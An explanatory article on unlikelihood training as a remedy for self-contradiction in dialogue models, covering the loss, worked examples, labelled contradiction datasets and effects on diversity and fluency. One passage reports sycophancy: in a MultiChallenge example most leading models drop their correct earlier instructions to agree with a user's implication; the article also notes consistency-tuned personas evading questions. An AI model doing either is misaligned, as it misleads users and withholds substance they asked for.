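# Unlikelihood training against contradictions in dialogue models, and its effect on the diversity of responses

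## Why do dialogue models contradict themselves?

A dialogue model is a program that takes the conversation so far and produces the next reply. Most such models today are neural networks that developers train on large collections of text, much of it human conversation. Their replies read fluently, but *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023), a survey of work up to 2022, lists two faults among the first problems that researchers noticed. The models gave inconsistent accounts of themselves, and they overused empty answers such as "I don't know". Unlikelihood training is a remedy for the inconsistency. It adds a penalty during training that makes unwanted replies, here contradictory ones, less probable. One concern is that it might also make empty answers more common, since a model is unlikely to contradict itself if its replies commit to nothing.

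### What counts as a contradiction

A contradiction is a reply that cannot be true together with something the same speaker said earlier or with that speaker's persona, a few sentences describing the character the model is to play. Suppose a model says it will spend the weekend walking its two dogs, then says five turns later that it has never owned an animal. Either reply would be fine alone, so checking each one against outside facts would not reveal the contradiction.

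A factual error is different from a contradiction. The statement that dogs are reptiles is false no matter who makes it or what came before, and a model can repeat it without contradicting itself. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), a test that questions artificial personas over many turns, scores the two faults separately. One persona in its transcripts was a retired school librarian but later said it worked at an elementary school in Mississippi, which is a contradiction. Another gave a tour company's web address at an unregistered domain, which is a factual error.

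Some contradictions appear only when three statements are combined. In the same test, a persona named its spouse, then said that person had died in 2004, then said it had married in 2018. Any two of these statements could be true together, so training only on pairs of sentences provides no examples of this kind of contradiction.

### How a model produces a reply

The model generates a reply one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the context and the reply so far. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats until the reply ends.

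The probabilities come from likelihood training, also called maximum likelihood estimation (MLE). Its raw material is conversation between people: a context $x$, which holds any persona sentences and the dialogue history, and the reply $y$ that a person actually gave. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, the work that first turned unlikelihood training against contradictions, write the loss for one example as

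$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the human reply, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters so as to make this sum smaller, which means raising the probability of each token that the person wrote, at the place where the person wrote it.

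Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which puts the loss on a more readable scale. For a single token, it is one divided by the token's probability, so a token with probability 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A high perplexity means that the model assigns the text a low probability.

A dialogue model can turn token probabilities into a reply in several ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial replies, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest total probability. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Nucleus sampling, a popular variant, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Beam search or repeated sampling can also return an n-best list of n candidate replies to one context, from which a later step chooses one. None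 of these procedures checks whether a reply agrees with the rest of the conversation. If a contradiction is the most probable reply, greedy decoding and beam search will tend to produce it, and sampling will sometimes produce it.

### Why contradictions stay probable

The loss above has terms only for words that people wrote. Probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of the human's word lowers the total for all other words, but the loss does not depend on how that total is divided among them. If the human wrote "blonde" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is about 0.69 whether the other 0.5 goes to "fair" and "golden" or to "brown" and "black". Nothing in the data marks "brown" as a reply that this speaker must not give.

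Likelihood training discourages contradictions only weakly. It pushes a model towards matching human conversation, and a model that did so perfectly would seldom contradict itself, because people seldom do. But a contradiction often depends on a single word, and the loss is spread over every word of every reply. The likelihood-trained model of Li and colleagues had a perplexity of 11.4 on a standard set of persona conversations, as good as the best systems of its time, but still did badly when they tested it for contradictions.

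For that test, the researchers measured how probable the second utterance in a pair was, given the first. Contradictory second utterances had an average perplexity of 12.5, compared with 36.7 for neutral ones, which neither follow from the first utterance nor conflict with it, so the contradictions were much more probable. When the researchers paired a neutral reply with a contradictory one and counted the reply with lower perplexity as the model's choice, the neutral reply was chosen 18% of the time.

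"Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training" attributes the problem to word overlap. A contradiction tends to reuse most of the words of the statement it contradicts, and the model cannot detect the incoherence. In one example, a speaker mentions twelve years of working in real estate. A near-copy of that sentence with "fifteen" in place of "twelve" had a perplexity of 3.1, while a correct paraphrase had 3.9, which means the model rated the contradiction as more likely. In another example, the perplexity of the reply "I love running" barely changed with what the speaker had said before. It was 25.5 after the speaker had said that they did not like running, and 26.2 after the speaker had said that they did.

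Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, studied the same weakness by having three of the best persona-based models of the time rank candidate replies by perplexity in 542 dialogues. Each dialogue had 31 candidates: the true reply, ten replies that followed from the persona, ten neutral ones and ten contradictions. All three models ranked a contradiction first much more often than the true reply, but so would a random choice, since there were ten contradictions for each true reply. The researchers then compared the words that carried the contradiction in the top-ranked replies with their counterparts in the true replies. The contradictory words had an average perplexity of 106.7 and their counterparts 280.1, which means the models gave higher probability to words that clashed with the persona than to words that fitted it.

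That gap probably overstates the general case, because it comes only from contradictions that a model had already ranked first, which have low perplexity by construction. In the only example that Kim and colleagues print in full, the persona includes the sentence "I am a blonde girl with short hair." In the true reply, the word "blonde" had a perplexity of 461.6, a probability of about 0.2%. In the contradictory reply, which asks about the other speaker's hair and adds "Mine is brown", the word "brown" had a perplexity of 17.25, a probability of nearly 6%. Averaged over the nine tokens of each reply, perplexity was roughly 12 for the true reply and 4.6 for the contradictory one.

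Overlap cannot fully explain this error, because the persona contains "blonde", not "brown". A better explanation is that the model had learned which words usually follow "mine is", and the persona hardly changed its predictions. The researchers also conclude that the models behaved more like plain language models than like models conditioned on a persona. The top-ranked contradictions had only slightly more overlap with the persona than the true replies did, scoring 16.3 against 15.7 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Overlap is therefore a plausible cause in cases like "twelve" and "fifteen", but neither group isolated its effect, for instance by comparing contradictions and consistent replies with equal overlap.

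Datasets from another field, natural language inference (NLI), contain the examples that likelihood training lacks. NLI is the task of labelling a pair of sentences as entailment (the second follows from the first), neutral or contradiction. In 2019 Sean Welleck and colleagues released Dialogue NLI, a dataset that applies these labels to persona sentences and dialogue utterances. Both of the studies above drew their test cases from it. Unlikelihood training uses the pairs labelled "contradiction" as examples of what a dialogue model should not say after a given statement.

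### How often current models contradict themselves

The models in those experiments are now six or seven years old. For recent models, PICon is the most direct measurement of contradiction in conversation. Kim and colleagues asked each persona 50 questions, many of them follow-ups to its earlier answers, and a judge model checked each answer against all the previous ones. They also tested 63 people with the same procedure.

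| Who answered | Answers free of contradiction | Questions answered with substance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 86% |
| Five sets of personas run on Gemini 3 Flash | 88–98% | 38–74% |
| Character.ai, a commercial companion service | 75% | 81% |
| Consistent LLM, a model fine-tuned for consistency | 96% | 20% |

Over 50 questions, a person gave about three contradictory answers, a Character.ai persona about twelve, and a Gemini persona between one and six. These figures are rough because each group had ten personas. Some of the human contradictions may also be judging errors, because in another part of the test the judge marked "I already answered that" as inconsistent.

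A model can have a low contradiction rate because its replies contain little information. Four of the five Gemini sets contradicted themselves less often than people did (middle column), but all five also dodged more questions (right-hand column). The model its makers tuned specifically for consistency often gave answers unrelated to the question.

Response diversity, in the everyday sense, is how much replies differ from one another in wording or meaning, whether for one context or across many. Galetzka and colleagues call a reply generic if it fits many contexts equally well, and a model that falls back on generic replies has low diversity across contexts. A model can evade questions in many different ways, so evasion does not necessarily mean low diversity. PICon did not measure diversity, so it gives a reason to look for a trade-off but no evidence of one.

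Longer exchanges under pressure produce more contradictions. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, had language models narrate interactive stories of up to 100 turns while a second model, playing the hero, tried to break the plot. The share of stories that ended with the narrator contradicting an established fact ranged from 40% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Qwen3-235B. The rate per turn is modest. GPT-5.2's stories lasted 33 turns on average, so it made about one such contradiction every 80 turns. With GPT-4o-mini as narrator, a cooperative player reduced the share of stories with a contradiction only from 60% to 56%, although the stories lasted about twice as long.

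The best models do even better in long prose with no second speaker. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.113 consistency errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 with reasoning, or about one error in every eleven stories, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.4 for the weakest open model. These counts include slips of style as well as contradictions, and they leave out any errors the automatic checker missed.

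*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of multi-turn chat, has a category called self-coherence. In one example, a model explains how to set up an e-reader and lists registration as the step after connecting to Wi-Fi. The user later remarks that, with the Wi-Fi connected, all that is left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models agreed, contradicting the earlier instructions. The six models first tested passed between 13.6% and 45.5% of the self-coherence cases, but these are not rates for ordinary chat, because the benchmark kept only conversations that at least three of the six had failed. In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel still described self-coherence as "stubbornly difficult" in *MultiChallenge Update*, with a best overall score of 65.67 on a revised version. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, now lists GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95. That score combines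 four skills, so it doesn't show how much of the gain is in self-coherence.

The e-reader case also suggests a cause that the experiments of 2019 and 2020 did not examine, which is sycophancy. The model abandons its earlier statement because the user has implied something else. Ma and colleagues suspect sycophancy in their narrators too, along with an older explanation, that training on the next word does not explicitly penalise inconsistency. Forgetting seems to explain little. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested whether seven recent models still followed a standing instruction up to twelve turns later. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could restate the instruction correctly when asked. Breaking a user's rule is not self-contradiction, but the pattern resembles that of the blonde persona, where the reply also failed to reflect information that was in the context.

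## How does unlikelihood training make a contradiction less probable?

Unlikelihood training began as a way to reduce repetition. In *Neural Text deGeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by greedy decoding. In its continuations, 44% of the four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. After a passage about a pilot whose plane was going down, the model produced "We're going to crash" again and again.

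The researchers blamed the likelihood loss for repetition. It rewards a good spread of probability over the whole vocabulary and puts little weight on which word ranks first, yet greedy decoding and beam search depend on the top-ranked words. For each position in the text, the researchers listed words that should not come next and penalised the probability of each. Repetition needs no human labels, because the list consists of the words already in the passage, minus the correct next word. The penalty cut the share of duplicates from 44% to 28%. A second stage, which penalised repeats in the model's own continuations, cut it to 6%, and perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

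### The loss

Li and colleagues wrote the penalty in a general form that covers other faults as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \beta(c)\, \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the candidate set, the words to penalise at position $t$, and $\beta(c)$ sets the weight of the penalty on each word $c$. Welleck and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. When Li and colleagues applied the loss to overused words, they made $\beta$ larger the more a model's use of a word exceeded human use.

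Training minimises this penalty together with the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts. When $\alpha$ is zero, the model trains on likelihood alone. In Li and colleagues' experiments on repetition in long answers, repetition fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased, and perplexity rose only at very high values of $\alpha$.

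A program can find repeated words by itself, but it cannot find contradictions by looking for words that have occurred before. The contradiction version therefore takes the labelled contradictions in Dialogue NLI as its negative examples. The candidate set at each position is simply the word that the negative reply has there. If $y^+$ is a consistent reply to context $x^+$, and $y^-$ a contradictory reply to context $x^-$, the loss for the two examples, with $\beta$ at 1, is

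$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^+_t \mid x^+, y^+_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{t} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x^-, y^-_{<t})\bigr)$$

The good and contradictory replies used in training may have different contexts, but some later work pairs them within the same conversation. *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models* (2022) built each training example from one conversation, one good reply and one contradictory reply, and applied the method to a chatbot with three billion parameters.

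The loss increases as the model assigns lower probability to words in positive examples or higher probability to words in negative examples.

| Probability of the word | Loss if it is in a positive reply, −log p | Penalty if it is in a negative reply, −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.010 |

The penalty rises steeply as the model's probability for a word approaches 1, and is almost zero when that probability is low. Lowering an already low probability further therefore reduces the penalty very little, which gives training a natural stopping point.

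### One training step

Suppose a speaker has said "I do not like running", and the training data contain a consistent reply, "I despise running", and a contradictory one, "I love running". The model computes a probability for each word of both replies. The probabilities below are invented, but if each word counts as one token and punctuation is left out, they give the replies roughly the perplexities that Li and colleagues measured before unlikelihood training.

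| Reply | Word | Probability | Contribution to the loss (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | I | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| | despise | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| | running | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| Contradictory | I | 0.3 | 0.357 |
| | love | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| | running | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The total is about 10.6. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would alter this total, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. This makes "despise" more probable after "I" in this context and "love" less probable. Each step has a small effect, and training repeats it over many thousands of pairs.

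Because every prediction uses the same parameters, the effect can spread to sentences outside the training data. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, observed this when they used a related loss against hostile replies. They applied the loss to 500 hostile sentences and tested the model on 500 others. On a dataset of Ubuntu support chat, a search found inputs that made 12.6% of the test sentences probable before this training and 2% after it.

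The table also shows that the penalty can fall mostly on a word that isn't at fault. The contradictory reply adds 0.41 to the loss, and nearly nine tenths of that comes from "I". The word "love", which carries the contradiction, adds only 0.05. The penalty on a word depends only on its probability, not on whether it causes the contradiction. A pronoun at the start of a reply has a high probability, while a contradictory word is often just one of many possible words at its position and so has a low one.

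### What happened to "I love running"

In the slightly longer context that Li and colleagues used, the speaker loves watching baseball and basketball but does not like running. They compared a likelihood-trained model with one that also had unlikelihood training, then repeated the comparison after deleting "not" from the context.

| Context | Reply | Perplexity, likelihood training | Perplexity, unlikelihood training |
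|---|---|---|---|
| Does not like running | "I love running" (contradiction) | 25.5 | 226.9 |
| | "I despise running" (consistent) | 29.9 | 9.4 |
| Does like running | "I love running" (consistent) | 26.2 | 3.1 |
| | "I despise running" (contradiction) | 42.8 | 247.1 |

Perplexity is an average per token, so these figures understate the change in the probability of a whole reply. With three tokens per reply, the first row means that the contradiction, "I love running", became about 700 times less probable. It went from being 1.6 times as probable as "I despise running" before unlikelihood training to about 14,000 times less probable afterwards.

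In the second pair of rows, the sentence "I love running" has a perplexity of 226.9 after one context and 3.1 after the other, and the contexts differ by a single "not". This rules out the simpler explanation that the model reduced contradictions by learning to avoid the sentence everywhere, even for the many speakers who need it. However, Li and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and the perplexity of a ready-made sentence does not show what the model would write on its own.

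It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. The likelihood-trained model had learned from Reddit threads and persona conversations, but not from the Dialogue NLI pairs. Ordinary likelihood training on the consistent pairs might therefore explain much of the fall from 29.9 to 9.4, but Li and colleagues report no model trained on those pairs alone. Such training would not explain the rise to 226.9 well, because it never directly lowers the probability of a contradiction, and the consistent pairs often share most of the contradiction's words.

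### The cost to harmless words

Li and colleagues penalise every word of a negative reply, so "I" and "running" take a penalty along with "love". Positive examples push back. The word "I" opens both replies in the training step above, so the loss at that position contains $-\log p$ from the consistent reply and $-\alpha \log(1-p)$ from the contradictory one. Their sum is smallest at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

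With $\alpha$ at 1, the loss on this pair is lowest when the model gives "I" a probability of 0.5. Training therefore raises the probability of 0.3 in the table. If "I" were nearly certain in human conversation, training on this pair would pull its probability well below that natural level. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises the best probability for this pair to 0.91, and adding positive examples that begin with "I" also raises it. These changes only partly offset the penalty on "I" unless positive examples greatly outweigh negative ones.

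"Running" is different because it follows "I despise" in the consistent reply and "I love" in the contradictory one, so the two examples train different predictions. The penalty on "running" is arguably well placed, because this speaker should name something else after "I love". The penalty on "love" is misplaced, because the speaker does love watching baseball, and penalizing "love" after "I" also makes "I love baseball" less probable. The contradiction lies in the combination of "love" and "running", which a penalty on single words can only approximate.

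The averages of Li and colleagues suggest that unlikelihood training makes consistent replies slightly less probable on pairs of sentences. The perplexity of entailing replies rose from 8.5 to 9.1 and that of neutral replies from 36.7 to 39.4, so "I despise running", which became much more probable, was not typical. On full dialogues, neutral replies became slightly more probable, with perplexity falling from 45.1 to 40.3.

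He and Glass had a more serious version of this problem. Frequent words from their hostile sentences became very improbable even in ordinary text, especially when the likelihood term had little weight. Their loss lowers $\log p$ itself, which has no lower limit, so training keeps reducing a word's probability however rare the word has become. This probably did more damage than unlikelihood training would have done, since its penalty fades as the word becomes less probable. They then exempted six common words ("you", "i", "me", "are", "to" and "do") and the marker that ends a reply, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" received a penalty. Such a list would help with "I", but it would not identify "love" as acceptable before "baseball".

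### Should a neutral reply count as much as a consistent one?

Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that unlikelihood training treats entailing and neutral replies as equally good. After "I do not like running", both "I despise running" and "I have two cats" count as positive examples, and the loss for both is $-\log p$. Shea and Yu also claim that the method does not explicitly reward entailing replies, which is wrong for Li and colleagues' version. That version raises the probability of every entailing reply in its data, though it does not reward them more than neutral ones.

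Most utterances in a conversation are neutral, meaning they neither entail nor contradict the speaker's persona. People rarely restate their hobbies, and a partner who did so at every turn would be tiresome. Shea and Yu's experiment illustrates this danger. They trained BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, with a reward of 1 for replies that entailed a persona sentence and −1 for replies that contradicted one, and they left out neutral replies. They tried two ways of weighting the examples, called GOLD and VaRMI, and had 30 people chat with each version and rate it from 1 to 5.

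GOLD raised the score for consistency with the persona from 3.67 to 4.30, but the score for conversation quality fell from 3.20 to 2.77. Several users complained that the chatbot ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead. VaRMI used the same data, also without neutral replies, and improved both scores, to 3.97 for consistency and 3.33 for quality. A model can therefore improve on both without neutral replies, and the weighting clearly matters. But Shea and Yu did not test an unlikelihood-trained model, so their results do not show that equal treatment is harmful. They suggest that the best consistency score may be closer to VaRMI's than to GOLD's.

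Including substantive replies among the positive examples also affects whether empty replies such as "I don't know" become more common.

### Can punishing single words make replies incoherent?

Shea and Yu's other objection is that punishing contradictions word by word "can lead to incoherent responses and uninterpretable behaviors". They cite *Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020), a paper on chatbots that ask people to donate to charity, but it contains no evidence for the claim. Its introduction says that methods which change the training objective "may lead to uninterpretable behaviors", citing the work of Li and colleagues as the example. The paper does not mention incoherence, and neither of the two earlier systems in its comparison used unlikelihood training.

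The worry is still reasonable for other reasons. Fluent text depends on common words, and unlikelihood training gives those words the largest penalties. Lowering their probability can also raise the probability of words that do not fit. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) describes this side effect in the version of the loss used against repetition.

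*Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest experimental support. It studies chatbots that play characters in a fantasy game and sometimes take on their partner's identity, such as a guest who announces that he is the thief. During training, a classifier checked some of the model's own replies and, when a reply seemed to come from the wrong character, checked it word by word to find where the error arose. One version of the model was penalized only for the word that looked most wrong, and another for every word the classifier flagged. Crowdworkers then held 100 conversations with each model and judged its replies.

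| Training | Replies with a mistaken identity | Replies with no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 6.45% | 76.0% |
| Penalty on one word | 7.13% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on all flagged words | 10.51% | 67.7% |

The broader penalty did more damage, as expected from Shea and Yu's argument. The narrower penalty did not help either, although its difference from the baseline in mistaken identities is small enough to be chance. Shuster and colleagues suspect that too many unpenalised words lead to the same mistake. For example, a speaker who must not call himself a thief can still call himself a robber or say that he has come to steal. They also used a classifier, rather than a labelled dataset, to decide which words were bad, which is an important difference from Li and colleagues' setting.

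The best evidence that unlikelihood training can reduce contradictions without making a model incoherent comes from *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which trained a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot with unlikelihood on DECODE, a dataset of replies that people had labelled as contradictory or not. The share of the model's replies that a classifier judged free of contradiction rose from 79.3% to 92.3%. On a separate set of persona conversations, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with a person's reply, stayed at 18.0. Incoherence would probably have lowered that score, but F1 is a crude check, because a reply can share words with a human one and still make little sense.

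*Click* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) compared unlikelihood training, which penalises individual words, with a whole-reply penalty for toxic language. The whole-reply penalty applies only until the total probability of a good reply exceeds that of a bad one by a set margin. Training can then lower the bad reply's probability through whichever words matter most, without necessarily making "I" less probable. Human judges nevertheless found no difference in fluency between the two methods, each of which won 21% of the comparisons. Their replies also had similar perplexities under a larger language model, 6.3 for unlikelihood and 6.5 for Click, against 5.2 for a model trained only on harmless replies. These fluency results are weaker evidence than they seem, because unlikelihood training did not reduce toxicity, and a penalty too weak to change the target behaviour may also have been too weak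 to harm fluency.

Shea and Yu's objection also applies in part to their own alternative. They give one reward to a whole reply, but the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. A reward of −1 for "I love running" therefore also lowers the probabilities of "I", "love" and "running". They argue that their model will not become incoherent because its training examples are all fluent sentences from human conversations. But the same is true of the Dialogue NLI sentences that Li and colleagues used.

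Li and colleagues tested the contradiction model by scoring ready-made sentences. They did not have people judge the replies it wrote, although they ran human evaluations for repetition and word frequency. The 13 trained models they released are all for those other two faults, so anyone who wants to inspect the contradiction model has to train it again from the published code.

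## Where do the labelled examples come from, and does the source matter?

Unlikelihood training needs examples of contradictions, which are rare in ordinary chat. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CDConv*, read 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots and found roughly one contradiction in every 30 turns. Researchers have therefore used rules to pair contradictory sentences, paid people to write contradictory replies, taken sentence pairs from sources other than dialogue, and provoked chatbots into contradicting themselves. The source matters because training lowers the probability of any reply labelled "contradiction", even if the label is wrong.

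### Contradictions inferred from facts

Dialogue NLI, which Li and colleagues used, gets its labels from a set of rules. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, started from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers played assigned personas. Other workers reduced each of the 10,832 persona sentences to a triple of two entities and the relation between them. For example, "I have a pet dog" became (I, have_pet, dog). A program then gave the same triple to any utterance by a speaker with that persona sentence if the utterance contained the word "dog" or closely resembled the sentence.

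Two sentences with the same triple count as entailment. A pair counts as neutral if, for example, one sentence is a greeting with no triple or the two triples are about unrelated things, such as a car and a pet. Contradictions come from changing one part of a triple, and they make up 110,110 of the 310,110 training pairs.

| What changes | Example | Training pairs | Test labels that people confirmed |
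|---|---|---|---|
| The relation | Disliking cooking / liking to cook | 21,716 | 68% |
| The entity | Being short / being seven feet tall | 78,394 | 67% |
| The number | Three sisters / four sisters | 10,000 | 88% |

For the last column, three crowdworkers labelled each test pair, and a label counted as confirmed if at least two of them chose it. They confirmed 71% of the contradictions overall, compared with 80% of the entailments. Nobody checked the training pairs in this way, but if they resemble the test pairs, people would fail to confirm about three in ten of the training contradictions.

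Part of the trouble is that contradiction is loosely defined. Welleck and colleagues also count two statements as contradictory if the same persona is unlikely to make both, as with "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor". Their rule for changed entities applies even to previous jobs, although someone can wait tables and later teach. Unlikelihood training on such a pair makes the model less likely to give a reply that may be true.

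The second sentence of a pair also helps predict the label even on its own. A classifier given only this sentence was right on 51.5% of the confirmed test pairs, while always guessing the most common label would have been right on 35%. Given both sentences, the same classifier was right on 90%. A dialogue model could therefore reduce its loss somewhat by making certain sentences less probable after any context. The "I love running" example suggests that Li and colleagues' model learned more than this.

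### Turning sentence pairs into replies

Li and colleagues converted these pairs into training data for two tasks. In the two-utterance task, the first sentence of a pair is the context and the second is the reply. The entailing and neutral pairs supply about 310,000 positive training examples, and the contradictions about 110,000 negative ones.

That ratio reduces the penalty on harmless words. If every reply in both groups began with "I", and α were 1, the loss would be lowest when the model gave "I" a probability of 0.74. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, that probability would be 0.5.

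The positive examples vary in quality. In about 95,000 of the entailing pairs, the two sentences occur together in a real conversation. In the other 105,000, they only share a triple, and Li and colleagues describe these pairs as noisier. The task also differs from ordinary conversation because both sentences usually describe the same speaker, so the model learns which statements can follow from a person's earlier statement but not how to answer someone else.

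In the more realistic full-dialogue task, the context is a Persona-Chat conversation, including the persona sentences. The program looks in it for a sentence with the same triple as the first sentence of a Dialogue NLI pair, then adds the pair's second sentence as the reply and keeps the pair's label. For example, if the persona includes "I have a pet dog", the program can add any sentence that Dialogue NLI pairs with a statement about having a dog.

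The labels in this method don't measure whether the added sentence answers the partner's last message, so a positive example may be a poor reply. Each label also depends on one matching sentence, so a reply that is neutral towards the sentence about the dog could still contradict another part of the persona.

### Contradictions written by people

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, objected that Dialogue NLI was only partly made by people and covers only persona conversations. For their own dataset, DECODE, they showed crowdworkers part of a conversation and asked them to add one or two utterances, so that the last one contradicted something the same speaker had said. The conversations came from four datasets with different subjects. Each crowdworker could write at most 20 examples, which limited the influence of any one person's habits.

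The workers wrote 17,713 contradictions, many of which do not involve personal facts. In one conversation, a speaker hopes the other will stay in touch with some old friends, then advises the other to forget about them. Three other workers checked some of the examples, and the 4,121 contradictions on which all three agreed went into the validation and test sets. The training set holds the remaining 13,592 contradictions and an equal number of ordinary replies from the same four datasets. In their experiment with BlenderBot, Adolphs and colleagues used the training set's contradictions as negative examples and its ordinary replies as positive examples.

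People who contradict themselves on request seem to leave traces in their wording. Nie and colleagues removed the contradictions from the test conversations by deleting the earlier turns that the last utterance contradicted. A classifier that read each conversation as one block of text had scored 96.9% on the original test, but it correctly labelled only 34.4% of the altered conversations as free of contradiction, apparently because it had learned how deliberate contradictions are worded. A classifier that compared the last utterance separately with each of the speaker's earlier ones labelled 78.4% of the altered conversations correctly.

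A dialogue model trained on DECODE might take a similar shortcut. The negative examples come from people who were trying to contradict someone, and the positive examples from people who were just chatting. The penalty could therefore teach the model to avoid the first group's writing style as well as contradiction. The deletion test covers only classifiers, so this is still a guess.

### Pairs from outside dialogue

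Song, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BoB*, avoided labelling dialogue by taking their examples from MNLI, a general inference dataset of English sentence pairs, and from its Chinese version. The first sentence of each pair stands in for the persona and the second for the reply. From MNLI, they used about 130,600 entailing pairs as positive examples and nearly the same number of contradictions as negative ones. They left out neutral pairs, which Li and colleagues had treated as positive.

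Their model can use such pairs because it splits the work between two decoders, the parts of the network that produce text. The first decoder drafts a reply from the persona and the partner's message. The second, which receives the unlikelihood training, revises the draft using only the persona. Because it never receives the partner's message, it can learn from two sentences without a surrounding conversation.

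In this part of the loss, the penalty on contradictions has a weight of 0.9, and the entailing pairs, which serve as positive examples, have a weight of 0.1. The model also trains on real dialogue with the ordinary loss, which presumably limits the damage to fluency. What it learned from MNLI carried over to dialogue. The model trained with the penalty gave contradictory persona replies much higher perplexity than consistent ones, while the model trained without it barely separated the two.

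*MoCoRP* (2025), a paper on persona-based dialogue, still presents Dialogue NLI, DECODE and BoB as background for work on consistency.

### Contradictions produced by chatbots

None of the training examples described so far is a contradiction that a chatbot produced. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, set out to collect such replies on a large scale. To elicit them, they used follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the other speaker has said. In a sample of 50 chatbot contradictions from the DECODE project, half had come after such questions.

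The researchers used a dialogue model's probabilities to find follow-up questions automatically. Deleting the turns between a follow-up question and the statement it refers to should leave the question probable, but deleting the statement itself should make it less probable. They selected the 4,350 conversations with the highest ratio of the question's probability after the first deletion to its probability after the second, and had eight models reply to each. The models included three generations of BlenderBot, two versions of Baidu's Plato, OPT-66B and ChatGPT.

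Three crowdworkers judged each reply against the earlier statement. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two of them saw a contradiction, and as noncontradictory only if all three saw none. The researchers discarded replies that only one worker had marked as contradictory. This left 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 noncontradictory replies.

Agreement between the workers was moderate. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.405 and 0.465, depending on how far back the earlier statement was. Chatbot contradictions are often harder to judge than human ones. When at least one worker saw a contradiction in a human-written reply from DECODE, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for chatbot replies.

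One of Plato-2's replies shows why. The speaker has just had a promising job interview and, when asked how it went, says that the company called back "to set up an interview". This is a contradiction only if it means the same interview rather than a second one.

Chatbots also sometimes contradict themselves within a single reply. OPT-66B, for example, wrote that it had been to a place before, then that the place was in a country it had never visited. Sato and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 48 of 400 chatbot contradictions, but in none of 200 human-written ones.

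The researchers call their dataset the first large collection of its kind, but *CDConv* had already provided 4,351 contradictory replies from two Chinese chatbots in 2022. To collect them, Zheng and colleagues asked a chatbot a question, then had a program rephrase or negate the question, or ask about something already mentioned. In one case, a chatbot was asked which animals it liked and answered "Dogs, cats", then said that it disliked cats. The first answer expresses a liking for cats only when read with its question, so a dataset of isolated sentence pairs would miss this contradiction.

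### Does training on chatbot contradictions help?

Sato and colleagues tested their data by training detectors, classifiers that decide whether a reply contradicts an earlier utterance. They trained each detector on 8,023 contradictory and 8,023 noncontradictory examples, except one, which used nearly twice as many from DECODE. For detectors trained on chatbot replies, the training data excluded replies from the chatbot used in the test. Half of the replies in each test were contradictory, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

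| Training data | Accuracy on human-written replies | Accuracy on replies from the eight chatbots | Accuracy on DECODE's human–chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General inference data (SNLI and MNLI) | 77.7% | 57.5–67.5% | 72.9% |
| Dialogue NLI | 77.1% | 54.0–60.0% | 73.6% |
| DECODE, same amount | 95.2% | 54.0–65.5% | 74.9% |
| DECODE, larger amount | 95.8% | 56.5–71.5% | 82.9% |
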